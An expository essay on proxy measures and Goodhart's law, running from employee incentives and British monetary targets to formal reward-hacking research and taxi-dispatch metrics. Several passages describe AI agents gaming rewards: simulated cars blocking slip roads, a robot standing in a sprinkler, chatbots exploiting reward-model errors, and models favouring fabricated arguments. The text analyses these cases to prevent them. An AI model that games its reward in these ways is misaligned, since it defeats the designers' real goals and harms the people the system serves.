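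Holmstrom and Milgrom found it puzzling that homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing a renovation on time, even though delays are common and miserable, and commercial construction contracts often include one. In their model, a builder enjoys working up to a point and will put in that much for a fixed wage, dividing the time however the customer likes. Suppose that is 40 hours a week, and the job's value is the square root of the product of the hours spent on careful work and the hours spent on keeping to schedule. An even split gives √(20 × 20) = 20. If the customer adds even a tiny bonus for punctuality, the builder has a reason to move all 40 hours to the schedule, and the job is worth √(0 × 40) = 0.

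A tiny bonus is so destructive because the builder is assumed to have no preference about how to spend the time. A builder who takes some pride in careful work wouldn't abandon it for a pound, so the milder formula in the table is the better guide. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a more ordinary explanation for the missing clauses, which is that homeowners keep changing the design and each change would cancel any deadline.

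Holmstrom and Milgrom cite some evidence from sales and fast food. Studies of electronics firms found that the difficulty of measuring individual sales best predicted whether a firm employed its own sales staff or used independent agents on commission. At McDonald's and Burger King, franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit incentive. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that franchisees have a reason to look after the business because they own it, but a salaried manager on a strong sales bonus might let it run down. Prendergast's (1999) review of research on incentives reports that later studies did find workers moving effort towards whatever their employers paid for. Those findings support the mechanism, but it is harder to say how often it is the real reason for weak incentives, since firms have other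 reasons to pay fixed wages.

Employers can also change the job or whom they hire for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, so that strong performance pay for the first doesn't draw effort away from the second. Chaigneau (2026) argues in *Misaligned Agents* that firms do best to hire managers who care more than the firm does about whatever is hard to measure, and then tie their pay strongly to what is easier to measure. This could explain why companies committed to social and environmental goals hire chief executives who believe in those goals but tie little of their pay to meeting them.

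### A proxy that could never mislead

An AI system in training usually has no fixed goodwill or outside interests to compete with its reward, so the reward can influence it as strongly as a very large bonus would influence an employee. It is therefore appealing to look for a proxy that is safe however hard the system pursues it.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) classifies proxies by comparing policies, which are rules for what the agent does in each situation. A proxy is hackable if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward, which expresses the intended objective. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and switching to a policy with a higher proxy score never lowers the true reward.

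"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. If the owner rewards it for both the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable, because no combination of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less.

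Ignoring small differences works similarly. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the owner can safely reward the robot for the number of rooms it cleans. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the count is misleading, because cleaning the attic and the bedroom earns more reward than cleaning only the kitchen but is worth just 2.5. Leaving things out is safe here as long as everything left out, taken together, matters no more than any single thing left in.

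A proxy that is unhackable when the robot's choices are fixed can become hackable once the robot can act at random. In the example where each room is worth 1 and the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom, a robot that cleans only the attic every day scores 1 and is worth 1. Another robot cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on nine days out of ten, chosen at random. On average, it scores 0.9 and is worth 1.9. The proxy ranks the first robot higher even though the second is worth more, so the proxy is hackable.

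Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens when the agent can choose any policy, including random ones. Both rewards are weighted sums of how often the agent does each thing in each situation, so each has a direction in which it rises fastest. If the two directions differ at all, and the agent can adjust those frequencies slightly in every possible way, some adjustment will raise one reward and lower the other. The only exceptions are a constant reward, from which the agent can learn nothing, and a proxy that ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, which is just the true reward in different units. Restricting the agent to policies that score close to the best doesn't help, because small adjustments in every direction are still possible among them.

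The one exception is an agent that has to choose from a finite list of policies, such as the robot that never acts at random. In that case, there is always an unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward. A designer can find one by gradually changing the true reward until it is about to reverse the order of two policies. At that point it ranks them equal, which makes it coarser than the true reward without contradicting it. This doesn't help the designer much, though, because the method requires the true reward to begin with.

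Unhackability is too strict a standard for proxies in one way and too lenient in another. It is too strict because a proxy counts as hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, however small the loss and however unlikely the agent is to find it. Skalse and colleagues admit that a dishwashing robot is unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, yet a policy that did so and left the dishes dirty would make the dishwashing reward hackable. They also say that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. Baker calculates that a measure at an angle of 10° to the intended objective can still deliver 97% of the surplus, but it is hackable, just as one at 80° is.

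This definition of "unhackable" is too lenient about ties. The robot that never acts at random and is rewarded for the attic and the bedroom can stop cleaning the kitchen without lowering its score. The owner then has two clean rooms instead of three, but the proxy still counts as unhackable because the score didn't rise. Ties matter in practice because agents tend to settle on whatever takes the least effort. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that a flawed evaluator may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. They expect training to push a language model towards the fabrication if it is easier to produce.

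### Comparing the agent with what came before

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy relative to a base policy, which is some existing way of behaving, such as ordinary human driving. A quantity qualifies as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on that proxy gets less true reward than the base policy did.

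The definition of reward hacking requires a sensible proxy. Training an agent on the exact opposite of the true reward would make things worse, but nobody would call that reward hacking. The definition also needs a threshold below which the result counts as hacking, because an agent that turns out mediocre hasn't necessarily hacked anything.

In one simulation, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic made up mostly of human drivers. The true reward is based on total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary driving, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But cars trained on average speed learn to block the motorway's slip roads. This raises the average speed by letting traffic on the motorway flow freely, while the drivers behind the blockage never get to work.

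In four other settings, Laidlaw and colleagues also found that the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but that training on the proxy alone produced an agent that earned less true reward than the base policy. One program sets lockdown rules in a simulated pandemic, using a proxy that leaves out the political cost. Another gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients, using a proxy that prioritizes saving money on insulin. A chatbot is trained on a small model of human preferences, while a larger one serves as the true reward. In a grid world, a robot that should be watering tomatoes can instead stand in a sprinkler, which makes all the tomatoes look watered to it.

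If the correlation holds only for familiar behaviour, an agent that stays close to familiar behaviour should be safer. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a version of this:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × D)) / r

Both gains are improvements over the base policy, measured in standard deviations, and r is the correlation. D (the chi-squared divergence) measures how far the agent's situations and actions have moved from those that are usual under the base policy. Suppose r is 0.8 and the agent has raised the proxy by one standard deviation. If D is 1, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If D is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

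D grows very quickly when the agent does things that the base policy rarely does. If the agent spends 10% of its time on something the base policy does 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, D is about 0.8. If the base policy does it only 0.1% of the time, D is about 9.8. Human drivers hardly ever block a slip road indefinitely, so an agent that often did this would have a large D relative to them.

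The practical method is to subtract a penalty based on D from the proxy during training. Chatbot developers already penalize straying from an earlier model, but that penalty compares the choices made in each situation, not the situations that result. The difference matters in the insulin simulation, where giving slightly less insulin each time looks like a small change to each choice but takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The table shows the true reward in each setting (higher is better).

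| Setting | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with usual penalty | Proxy with penalty based on D | Trained on true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tried |
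| Tomato robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The new penalty does better than the usual one in all five settings, though only slightly for the chatbot. In the pandemic setting, it achieves only a small part of what training on the true reward does. These results use the best penalty strength for each method, and finding that strength requires the true reward, which a real designer doesn't have. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the new penalty works over a wider range of strengths, so a designer who has to guess the strength is less likely to choose a bad one.

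Their definition is easier to satisfy than Skalse and colleagues', as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes. In the version of the taxi example with square roots, the company optimised speed alone. Speed is hackable by the stricter definition, because giving up the last of the safety raised the score and lowered the company's value. By the looser definition, no reward hacking has occurred if the company's starting point is the base policy, because the final value of 10 is still better than the original 6.3.

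A poor base policy therefore makes the test easy to pass. The test also compares averages, so an agent that usually does a little better than the drivers it replaced can pass even if it very occasionally does something disastrous.

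## Goodhart's law and the four ways a measure fails

Central bankers had trouble with correlated proxies long before anyone trained an agent on one. The problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after an observation made in 1975 by Charles Goodhart, a British economist then advising the Bank of England. A statistical relationship that central banks had hoped to use to control inflation had just broken down.

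### Money in Britain in the early 1970s

Central banks could not control inflation directly, so they began setting targets for the amount of money in the economy. Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that each country chose the definition of money that had so far had the most stable relationship with national income, and hence with inflation.

Britain had several definitions of money. M1 is roughly cash plus money in current accounts, and M3 adds deposits that earn interest. Economists at the Bank of England fitted equations that predicted how much money people and firms would hold, given their incomes and interest rates. One of these economists concluded that such equations explained the past well enough to be a useful guide for policy. Hacche's *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* soon had to re-examine that finding in light of more recent experience.

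That experience followed a 1971 reform, which Goodhart (2014) describes as an insider in *Competition and Credit Control*. Until then, the authorities had capped bank lending, and the big banks had run a cartel that fixed the interest rates they paid and charged. The reform abolished the caps and the cartel. Bank lending and M3 then grew far faster than the old equations implied, and over half a year in 1973 M3 rose at an annual rate of almost 30%.

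Nobody could have found the reason in the data, because the gap between lending and deposit rates had never changed under the cartel. Once the banks were competing, they raised deposit rates and held down lending rates. At times the gap turned negative, and a company could make money by borrowing from one bank and depositing the loan in another. These deposits increased M3, although nobody had spent anything. The Bank had planned to restrain lending by making banks place "special deposits" with it, but banks that were short of funds bid even harder for them, which narrowed the gap further. M1, which Goodhart had urged the Bank to concentrate on before the reform, stayed close to what the equations predicted.

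In *Problems of Monetary Management* (a reprint of his 1975 conference paper), Goodhart (1984) called the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy". At that conference, in Sydney, he proposed his law that a statistical pattern people have observed "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a joke and based it on limited observation. He later told an interviewer, in Radix UK's *Big data*, that he is better known for this throwaway line than for maybe hundreds of more serious articles.

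The companies that borrowed in order to deposit wanted a small profit, and M3 rose as a side effect. They weren't trying to meet or defeat anyone's target, so the case that gave the law its name involved hardly any gaming, although people now cite the law mostly to explain gaming.

It is also hard to say how much damage the targets themselves did. Goodhart points out that the oil shock and the property boom and bust of 1973–74 would have weakened the old relationships anyway, but he was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for whichever kind of money a country had targeted. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a discussion paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, cites some support for this. Andersen (1985) compared a range of developed economies and found that, in each, the targeted kind of money had a different relationship with the economy from the untargeted kinds.

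### Three claims under one name

The American psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a similar idea by studying social programmes, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) says he arguably has the better claim to it. In Campbell's version, the more a society bases decisions on a number, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will corrupt the activity it is supposed to monitor. Campbell thought achievement tests could be a good guide to what pupils know as long as teachers aimed at general competence. Once teachers aimed at the scores instead, he expected the tests to lose their value and the teaching to suffer.

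The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997, about audits of British universities, that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." One of her examples was the upper second-class degree. The more people expect every student to get one, the less it reveals about any particular student.

Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern make different claims. Goodhart says that a relationship people have only observed may stop predicting outcomes once somebody relies on it for control, even if nobody is dishonest. Campbell says that relying on a measure damages both the number and the activity behind it, and that the damage grows with the stakes. Strathern's claim is about whether the measure still measures anything, and it omits Goodhart's qualifier "tend to".

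One formulation of the law can be true when another is false. Suppose a university improves its teaching so much that every student earns an upper second. Strathern would be right that the degree class no longer distinguishes between students, but nothing has been corrupted, and the students know more than before.

### Why half of a high score may be luck

Manheim and Garrabrant identify four mechanisms by which a measure can lose its link with a goal. The simplest, which they call regressional, requires only that the measure contain some error.

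Suppose an employer tests 100 applicants, and each applicant's score is the sum of their real value to the employer and their luck on the day:

score = value + luck

An applicant's score is the sum of value and luck, which are independent and have the same distribution, with an average of zero. If an applicant scores 3, value and luck each contribute 1.5 on average, because neither is more likely than the other to account for the larger part. The same reasoning applies to every score, so on average half of any high score is luck.

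If value and luck are independent and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, their sum has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The top score is therefore about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.5 on average, and the top scorer's value is on average half that, about 1.8. An employer who could see value directly would choose someone with a value of about 2.5 on average.

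| Applicants | Top score | Top scorer's value | Highest value among the applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

Testing more applicants keeps improving the hire, although each tenfold increase helps less than the one before. The gap between the winner's score and the winner's value also keeps growing. The employer should still hire the top scorer, who is the best choice on the evidence, but should not expect that person's value to be 3.5.

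With a noisier test, less of the score is value. The share that is value equals the variance of value divided by the combined variance of value and luck. If luck has twice the standard deviation of value, it has four times the variance, so only a fifth of a high score is value, and the best of 100 is worth about 1.1 standard deviations of value above average.

Central banks may have made this mistake when they chose their targets. They looked for the kind of money that had the most stable past relationship with income, but that stability was probably partly due to chance, so some of it would have disappeared even if nobody had targeted that kind of money. This could explain part of the pattern that Goodhart and Andersen noticed.

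### When more selection stops helping

In the table, a better score always meant a better applicant on average, because extreme luck was as rare as extreme ability. Suppose instead that a fault in the marking software adds bogus points, anywhere from fifty to many thousands, to the score of one applicant in 100, chosen at random. If any applicants get bogus points, the one who gets the most will almost certainly win. That person is on average no better than anyone else, so their expected value is 0.

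| Applicants | Chance of at least one faulty score | Winner's value without the fault | Winner's value with the fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10% | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 18% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 2.3 | 0.0 |

With the fault, the employer does best with 20 or 25 applicants, and with 1,000 would do about as well by choosing at random.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general results of this kind and distinguishes light-tailed errors from heavy-tailed ones. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, as with financial returns. When two independent heavy-tailed quantities have a very large sum, usually one of them is enormous and the other is ordinary.

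Suppose value and error are independent, and someone accepts only candidates whose score exceeds some bar. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than value's tail, raising the bar eventually brings the average value of accepted candidates back to the population average. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. If the error's tail is light enough and value has no upper limit, raising the bar increases the average value of accepted candidates without limit.

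The paper mainly examines whether chatbot developers' usual precaution, a penalty for straying from an earlier model, is adequate. In this kind of training, the reward comes from a reward model, a program trained to predict human ratings, and the penalty is based on the KL divergence.

This precaution fails when the error is heavy-tailed. Suppose the earlier chatbot very rarely gives an answer that the reward model overrates by more than t points. If it instead gives such answers with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves as before, its average reward rises by roughly 10 points or more, whatever t is. The KL divergence is approximately the new probability multiplied by the logarithm of how many times more likely those answers have become.

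| Overrated by more than | New frequency | KL divergence if the old frequency was 1/t³ (heavy tail) | KL divergence if the old frequency was e⁻ᵗ (light tail) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 points | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 points | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With a light tail, the chatbot can gain those 10 points only by changing its behaviour a great deal. With a heavy tail, it can gain them with almost no change, by giving one vastly overrated answer in 100,000 while the other 99,999 get no better. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. They think training would more likely change the chatbot's behaviour a lot, in which case its answers might really improve.

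They also examined the scores that two openly available reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, gave to tens of thousands of texts, some made of random symbols and some written by a chatbot. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result on random symbols. They then looked for texts with extremely high scores, using a search method designed for attacking language models. The highest-scoring text it found scored about 2.2, compared with about 0.3 for an ordinary answer. Giving that text one time in 100 would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of more than 13. The worst case didn't seem to be happening, though these models were small even in 2024, and nobody can search all the possible texts, of which there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰.

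Light tails aren't enough to make a measure safe, because the reassuring results also require the error to be independent of value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a test is exact for very good and very bad applicants but adds random error, with a standard deviation of 2, to the score of everyone whose value lies between −1 and 1. The error averages zero for everybody and has a light tail. Even among 100 applicants, the winner is almost certain to come from the middle group, because luck can raise only their scores. The winner will hardly ever be worth more than 1, however many people the employer tests.

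Something like this probably happens in real reward models. In earlier experiments, Gao and colleagues (2023) found that training a chatbot harder on a small reward model eventually made its answers worse, which shouldn't happen if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the answers a reward model overrates most tend to have features people dislike.

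A designer can try to remove the heavy tail by capping the reward. Researchers who train programs on Atari video games routinely do this, limiting each change in score to between −1 and 1. Capping works less well if the goal itself has a heavy tail. If a trading program's penalty were capped at the level for a thousand-pound loss, it would receive the same penalty for losing the whole firm.

### Extremes, interventions and opponents

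The second mechanism, which Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal, doesn't depend on luck. People learn how a measure relates to a goal under ordinary conditions, but pursuing a very high score takes them into conditions where the relationship is different. For example, the relationship between height and wind speed changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. Someone who learned the relationship perfectly from measurements near the ground, then went as high as possible to find wind, would have no warning of the change. A measure can also fail this way without such a boundary, because a straight line may fit a curve very well over the observed range but not beyond it. This happened to the taxi company that optimised speed alone, since more speed added value only until the company had to sacrifice safety to go any faster.

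In the causal mechanism, the person using the measure changes the relationship by acting on it. Suppose an energy company measures the wind across a region and builds hundreds of windmills in the windiest valley. Windmills slow the wind, so the measurements the company used to choose the valley no longer describe the wind there. Those measurements were correct before the company built the windmills, and it need not have misunderstood anything about wind. Goodhart's own case is mostly of this kind, because the authorities' reform changed what a rise in M3 meant.

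People can also break the relationship between a measure and a goal by acting on something that affects both. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a teacher whose pupils take two tests, where those who do well on one usually do well on the other. If the teacher drills everyone in exam technique, scores on both tests may rise, but a pupil's score on one test then predicts their score on the other less well. The teacher could also alter the marks, which raises the measure without improving learning.

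The fourth mechanism, adversarial, involves another agent with its own goals. The standard example is a story about colonial India, which Manheim and Garrabrant call "supposed". In the story, the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras and killed them, and India ended up with more cobras than before.

An opponent can exploit a measure without changing any scores. Suppose an employer hires by interview, and interview performance reflects ability and some luck. A recruitment agency earns a higher fee on some of its candidates, and it knows from experience who interviews better or worse than their ability warrants. It sends the employer high-fee candidates who interview better than they should and low-fee candidates who interview worse. The employer hires the candidates who interview best, and most of them are high-fee. Nobody has lied or coached anyone. Fees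 and interview performance may be unrelated across all the agency's candidates, but the agency's selection makes them correlated among the candidates the employer sees.

These mechanisms often operate together, but they call for different responses. A more accurate test reduces the regressional problem, but a perfectly accurate count of dead cobras would have encouraged cobra breeding just as much.

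### How often true reward rises and then falls

Many people who cite Goodhart's law have in mind a pattern in which pursuing a proxy first helps the true goal and then hurts it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) measures how often this happens in small artificial worlds where the true reward can be calculated exactly.

Karwowski and colleagues used four kinds of world. In the first, an agent moves around a square grid of 2 × 2 to 14 × 14 cells. The second is a grid with a cliff along the bottom row, where an agent that walks beside the edge may slip off. The third has up to 512 states, and chance determines where each action leads. The fourth is a tree in which each action takes the agent down one branch. They also varied how much future rewards counted and how many states carried any reward.

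For each world they drew two reward functions at random. One was the true reward, and they made ten proxies by blending it with the other in different proportions:

proxy = (1 − t) × true reward + t × other reward

The proxy is identical to the true reward at t = 0 and unrelated to it at t = 1. The researchers then computed how an agent would behave under increasing optimisation pressure, from choosing almost at random to maximising the proxy, and recorded how much true reward it earned at each level.

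True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments. In most of the others it kept rising. The 19.3% includes falls of any size, and small falls were much more common than large ones. Falls tended to be larger when the proxy was further from the true reward, and somewhat smaller when the agent gave less weight to future reward. The number of states made no clear difference.

The 19.3% does not estimate how often real projects go wrong, because nobody chooses a proxy by blending in random numbers, and a different mixture of blends would have given a different figure. The falls are more interesting because they occurred in worlds with no opponents and no faulty sensors, and Karwowski and colleagues can explain them with geometry.

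Suppose a person in a fenced field is told to get as far east as possible, but whoever gave the instruction really wants progress to the north-east. Walking east across open ground serves both purposes. Then the walker reaches a fence that runs mostly south and slightly east. If the fence runs 70° south of east, every 100 metres walked south along it takes the walker 34 metres further east but loses 42 metres of progress to the north-east. The instruction and the goal are the same as before, but the fence blocks the route that served both.

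If the real goal had been only 10° north of east, the walker following the same fence would still have made 17 metres of useful progress for every 100 walked. True reward falls if the angle between the goal and the proxy is larger than the angle between the proxy and a line perpendicular to the fence.

Karwowski and colleagues represent each possible policy as a point that records how often the agent takes each action in each state. The limits on what the agent can do always give the set of these points a convex shape with flat sides. An agent that keeps improving its proxy score as fast as it can will hit one side after another, and each time it must turn further away from the direction in which the proxy rises fastest. After each turn, the proxy rises more slowly and the agent is more likely to reduce the true reward, so the danger grows with optimisation pressure.

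This also suggests when to stop. Suppose the designer doesn't know the true reward but is confident that its angle to the proxy is at most θ. Karwowski and colleagues' rule is to stop as soon as

proxy gained per unit of movement < sin θ × the most a unit of movement could gain in open ground

In the field, the threshold is sin 45°, or 0.71. The walker gains only 0.34 metres of easting per metre of fence, so under the rule the walker stops at the fence. If θ is 10°, the threshold is 0.17 and the walker can carry on. The rule guarantees that true reward never falls during training, as long as θ is large enough.

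In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall, but stopping early lost an average of about 10% of the true reward in the worlds governed by chance, 20% in the trees, 30% in the ordinary grids and 44% beside the cliff. The losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. The rule loses reward because it stops when progress on any goal within the angle θ might begin to reverse, even though progress on most such goals would continue. About four runs in five wouldn't have had a fall even without the rule.

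Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend stopping early mainly where avoiding a fall in the true reward is essential. A designer also has to estimate the angle θ, and the guarantee no longer holds if the estimate is too small. They suggest estimating θ from a few expensive checks of the true reward, such as expert judgements, and sketch a method that adds checks only when training reaches a point where their results matter.

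### Ambulances, hospitals and the word "law"

Setting targets would be pointless if a measure always stopped being a good one once it became a target. England's health service is a test case, because in the early 2000s the government set targets across it and managers who missed them risked losing their jobs.

Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. The public administration scholars Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood (2006) documented that some services manipulated their records so that responses of slightly more than eight minutes appeared to have taken slightly less, as Campbell would have expected. Goodhart had also noticed that authorities who set a target often want to show that somebody has met it, which gives them a reason to overlook manipulation.

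Hospitals had targets for how long patients waited for treatment. The economist Carol Propper and her co-authors compared England with Scotland, which had a similar health service but didn't put its managers under the same pressure. They found that waits in England did fall. The comparison helps rule out causes the two countries shared, such as new medical techniques, but it couldn't by itself show whether records had been altered.

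A service can improve even while it manipulates its records. Suppose an ambulance service handles 1,000 emergencies a year and reaches 600 of them in time. After the government sets a response-time target, the service hires more crews and reaches 700, then alters the records of another 60 to report 760. The measure used to be exact and now overstates the true figure by 60, but 100 more patients a year get an ambulance in time. A service that hired nobody and altered 160 records would also report 760.

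So Strathern's sentence is too strong if "good" means good for improving a service. Goodhart's "tend to" fits the evidence better, though only part of his law is as dependable as the word "law" suggests. If a measure contains independent error, high scores will overstate value, no matter who uses the measure or how honest everyone is. The other mechanisms depend on circumstances. They are most likely to matter when people have strong reasons to raise the score and it is easier to do so without serving the goal, as when changing a recorded time is easier than hiring a crew.

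Goodhart's law is a good reason to distrust the reported 760. It doesn't predict how far or how soon a measure will drift from its goal, or imply that people will end up worse off than if nobody had set the target. To find out whether patients were better off, somebody would have to look at evidence that the ambulance service had no reason, or no opportunity, to alter.

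## Taxi dispatch: what should the dispatcher maximise?

A taxi dispatcher has much the same job as an ambulance dispatcher, since both send scattered vehicles to people who call at unpredictable times and places. But no government tells a taxi company what to aim for, so the company must choose its own measure. On ride-hailing platforms such as Uber and China's DiDi, the dispatcher is a program that maximises whatever measure its designers give it.

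*RideGym* (Zhao, Hu and Li, 2026) defines the task formally for a simulator. At each step, the dispatcher sees the waiting riders, the position of every car and the trips already under way. It can assign each rider to one car or leave the rider waiting, and riders who wait too long cancel. An automated taxi driver has to balance conflicting goals within a single trip, but a dispatcher also has to decide whose trip comes first.

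With ten riders and ten free cars, there are more than 3.6 million ways to give each rider a car. Mathematicians have had an efficient method for finding the best set of pairs since the 1950s. The method needs a score for every possible pair of rider and car, and the difficulty is deciding what should raise a pair's score.

### Two riders and two cars

In a simple example, cars travel along a straight road at 1 km a minute. One free car is at kilometre −2 and another is at kilometre 1. A rider calls from kilometre 0, and a moment later another calls from kilometre 4.

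If the dispatcher immediately sends each caller the nearest free car, the first rider gets the car at 1 and waits 1 minute. The second rider gets the only car left, at −2, and waits 6 minutes. If the dispatcher holds off until it has both calls, it can send the car at −2 to the first rider, who waits 2 minutes, and the car at 1 to the second, who waits 3 minutes.

| | Nearest car at once | Both matched together | Second rider refused |
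| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Riders served | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Waits (minutes) | 1 and 6 | 2 and 3 | 1 |
| Average wait of riders served | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Distance driven empty (km) | 7 | 5 | 1 |

Sending the nearest car is not always worse. If the rider at 4 had called first, the same rule would have produced waits of 3 and 2 minutes. If the dispatcher is judged by the average wait among riders served, or by the distance driven empty, the best policy is to refuse the second rider. A shorter average wait means better service while the dispatcher serves everybody, but not once refusing riders is the easiest way to shorten it. This is the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

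Dispatchers rarely refuse riders outright, but they can lose them. Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *An End-to-End Reinforcement Learning Based Approach*, tested several methods in a simulator that replays ten-minute stretches of DiDi's 2023 records. In the test with the most drivers, a greedy method completed 83% of orders. A method that DiDi used widely, which delays some matches to allow better ones, cut the average pickup distance by 21% but completed only 77% of orders. The average covers only the orders that the platform served, so part of the reduction may have come from losing riders who were hard to reach.

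Delaying a match can still make sense. Yue and colleagues point out that a rider may do better to wait a few seconds for a driver half a mile away than to take one three miles away immediately. Their method also delays matches, and in the same test it completed 85% of orders with pickups 28% shorter than the greedy method's. They developed it at DiDi and tested it on DiDi's simulator, so the comparison isn't independent, but it shows that a dispatcher can shorten pickups and still complete most orders.

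The default score in Zhao and colleagues' simulator has a subtler version of the same problem. It adds points for each rider assigned to a car and for the length of the trip, and subtracts points for the time between the request and the drop-off. Suppose the score is 2 points per rider plus 1 per kilometre, minus half a point per minute. A 3 km trip that takes 3 minutes, with a 2-minute pickup, scores 2 + 3 − 2.5 = 2.5. With a 12-minute pickup, it scores 2 + 3 − 7.5 = −2.5. Assigning nobody scores 0, and there is no penalty when a rider gives up, so the dispatcher scores higher by leaving this rider waiting. The longer the rider waits, the lower the score for serving them. Users of the simulator can replace the default score with their own.

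### Completed trips and accepted offers

Counting completed trips rewards the dispatcher for serving people, but it also favours short trips. In an hour, one car can complete six 10-minute trips or two 30-minute ones. If cars are scarce, a dispatcher that maximises the count will leave people who need a long ride, such as to the airport, waiting. Under ordinary dispatching, more trips usually mean that the service has met more of the city's needs, but a dispatcher can also raise the count by replacing long trips with short ones, which doesn't necessarily meet more of those needs.

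The completion rate, which is completed trips divided by requests, can stay the same when the service gets worse. Suppose that on a good day 100 people open the app, 80 request a car and 72 get one. On a bad day the app shows much longer waits, so only 30 of the 100 request a car and 27 get one. The completion rate is 90% on both days. This is a causal failure, because the quality of the service changes who makes a request.

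DiDi monitors the completion rate, drivers' total income and the answer rate, which is the number of trips drivers accept divided by the number of requests. An accepted trip is a weaker sign of success than a completed one, because the driver or the passenger can still cancel. If a platform divided by the number of offers instead of requests, its dispatcher could raise the rate by never offering drivers the trips they dislike.

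*Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes a dispatcher that DiDi fully deployed in a major international market in late 2021. Every two seconds, it scores the possible pairs of rider and driver. The score rises with the fare and with the value of the trip's destination, which the dispatcher learns from what drivers go on to earn there. A penalty, such as one for pickup distance, lowers the score, and the dispatcher multiplies the result by its estimate of the chance that the trip will be completed. A £10 trip to a quiet suburb can therefore score lower than an £8 trip to a busy station.

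The program also discards pairs with a low chance of completion. It keeps adjusting the cut-off to raise the completion rate plus one tenth of the answer rate, so its designers chose to give acceptance a tenth of the weight of completion.

The choice of measure can change which dispatcher looks best. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues first compared the new program with two rivals in simulations of three cities. In two of the cities it came first on every measure. In the third, it was best on completion, one rival was best on acceptance and the other on income. Riders in that city cancelled unusually often after a driver had accepted, so many accepted rides were never completed. The winner on acceptance improved it by an average of 8.3%, but over only three days and with a standard deviation of 4.7 points. Picking a winner from such noisy figures risks the regressional failure, in which part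 of the winning margin is luck.

DiDi then tried a restricted version of the new program on real riders for two weeks in five cities, alternating every three hours with its usual program. The table shows the percentage change in each measure. The last row is a simple average of the five cities.

| City | Driver income | Completion rate | Answer rate | Share of calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
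| I | +1.98 | +0.26 | +0.09 | 36% |
| II | +1.26 | +0.68 | +0.53 | 50% |
| IV | +0.28 | +0.45 | +0.46 | 8% |
| V | −0.74 | −0.82 | −0.87 | 4% |
| VI | +0.15 | −1.10 | −0.30 | 2% |
| Average weighted by calls | +1.34 | +0.42 | +0.30 | |
| Average with equal weights | +0.58 | −0.11 | −0.02 | |

In City VI, drivers earned slightly more while a smaller share of riders got a trip. This may be due to chance, since the two smallest cities together had only 5% of the calls. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suggest instead that a short-sighted dispatcher already works well where riders and drivers are sparse.

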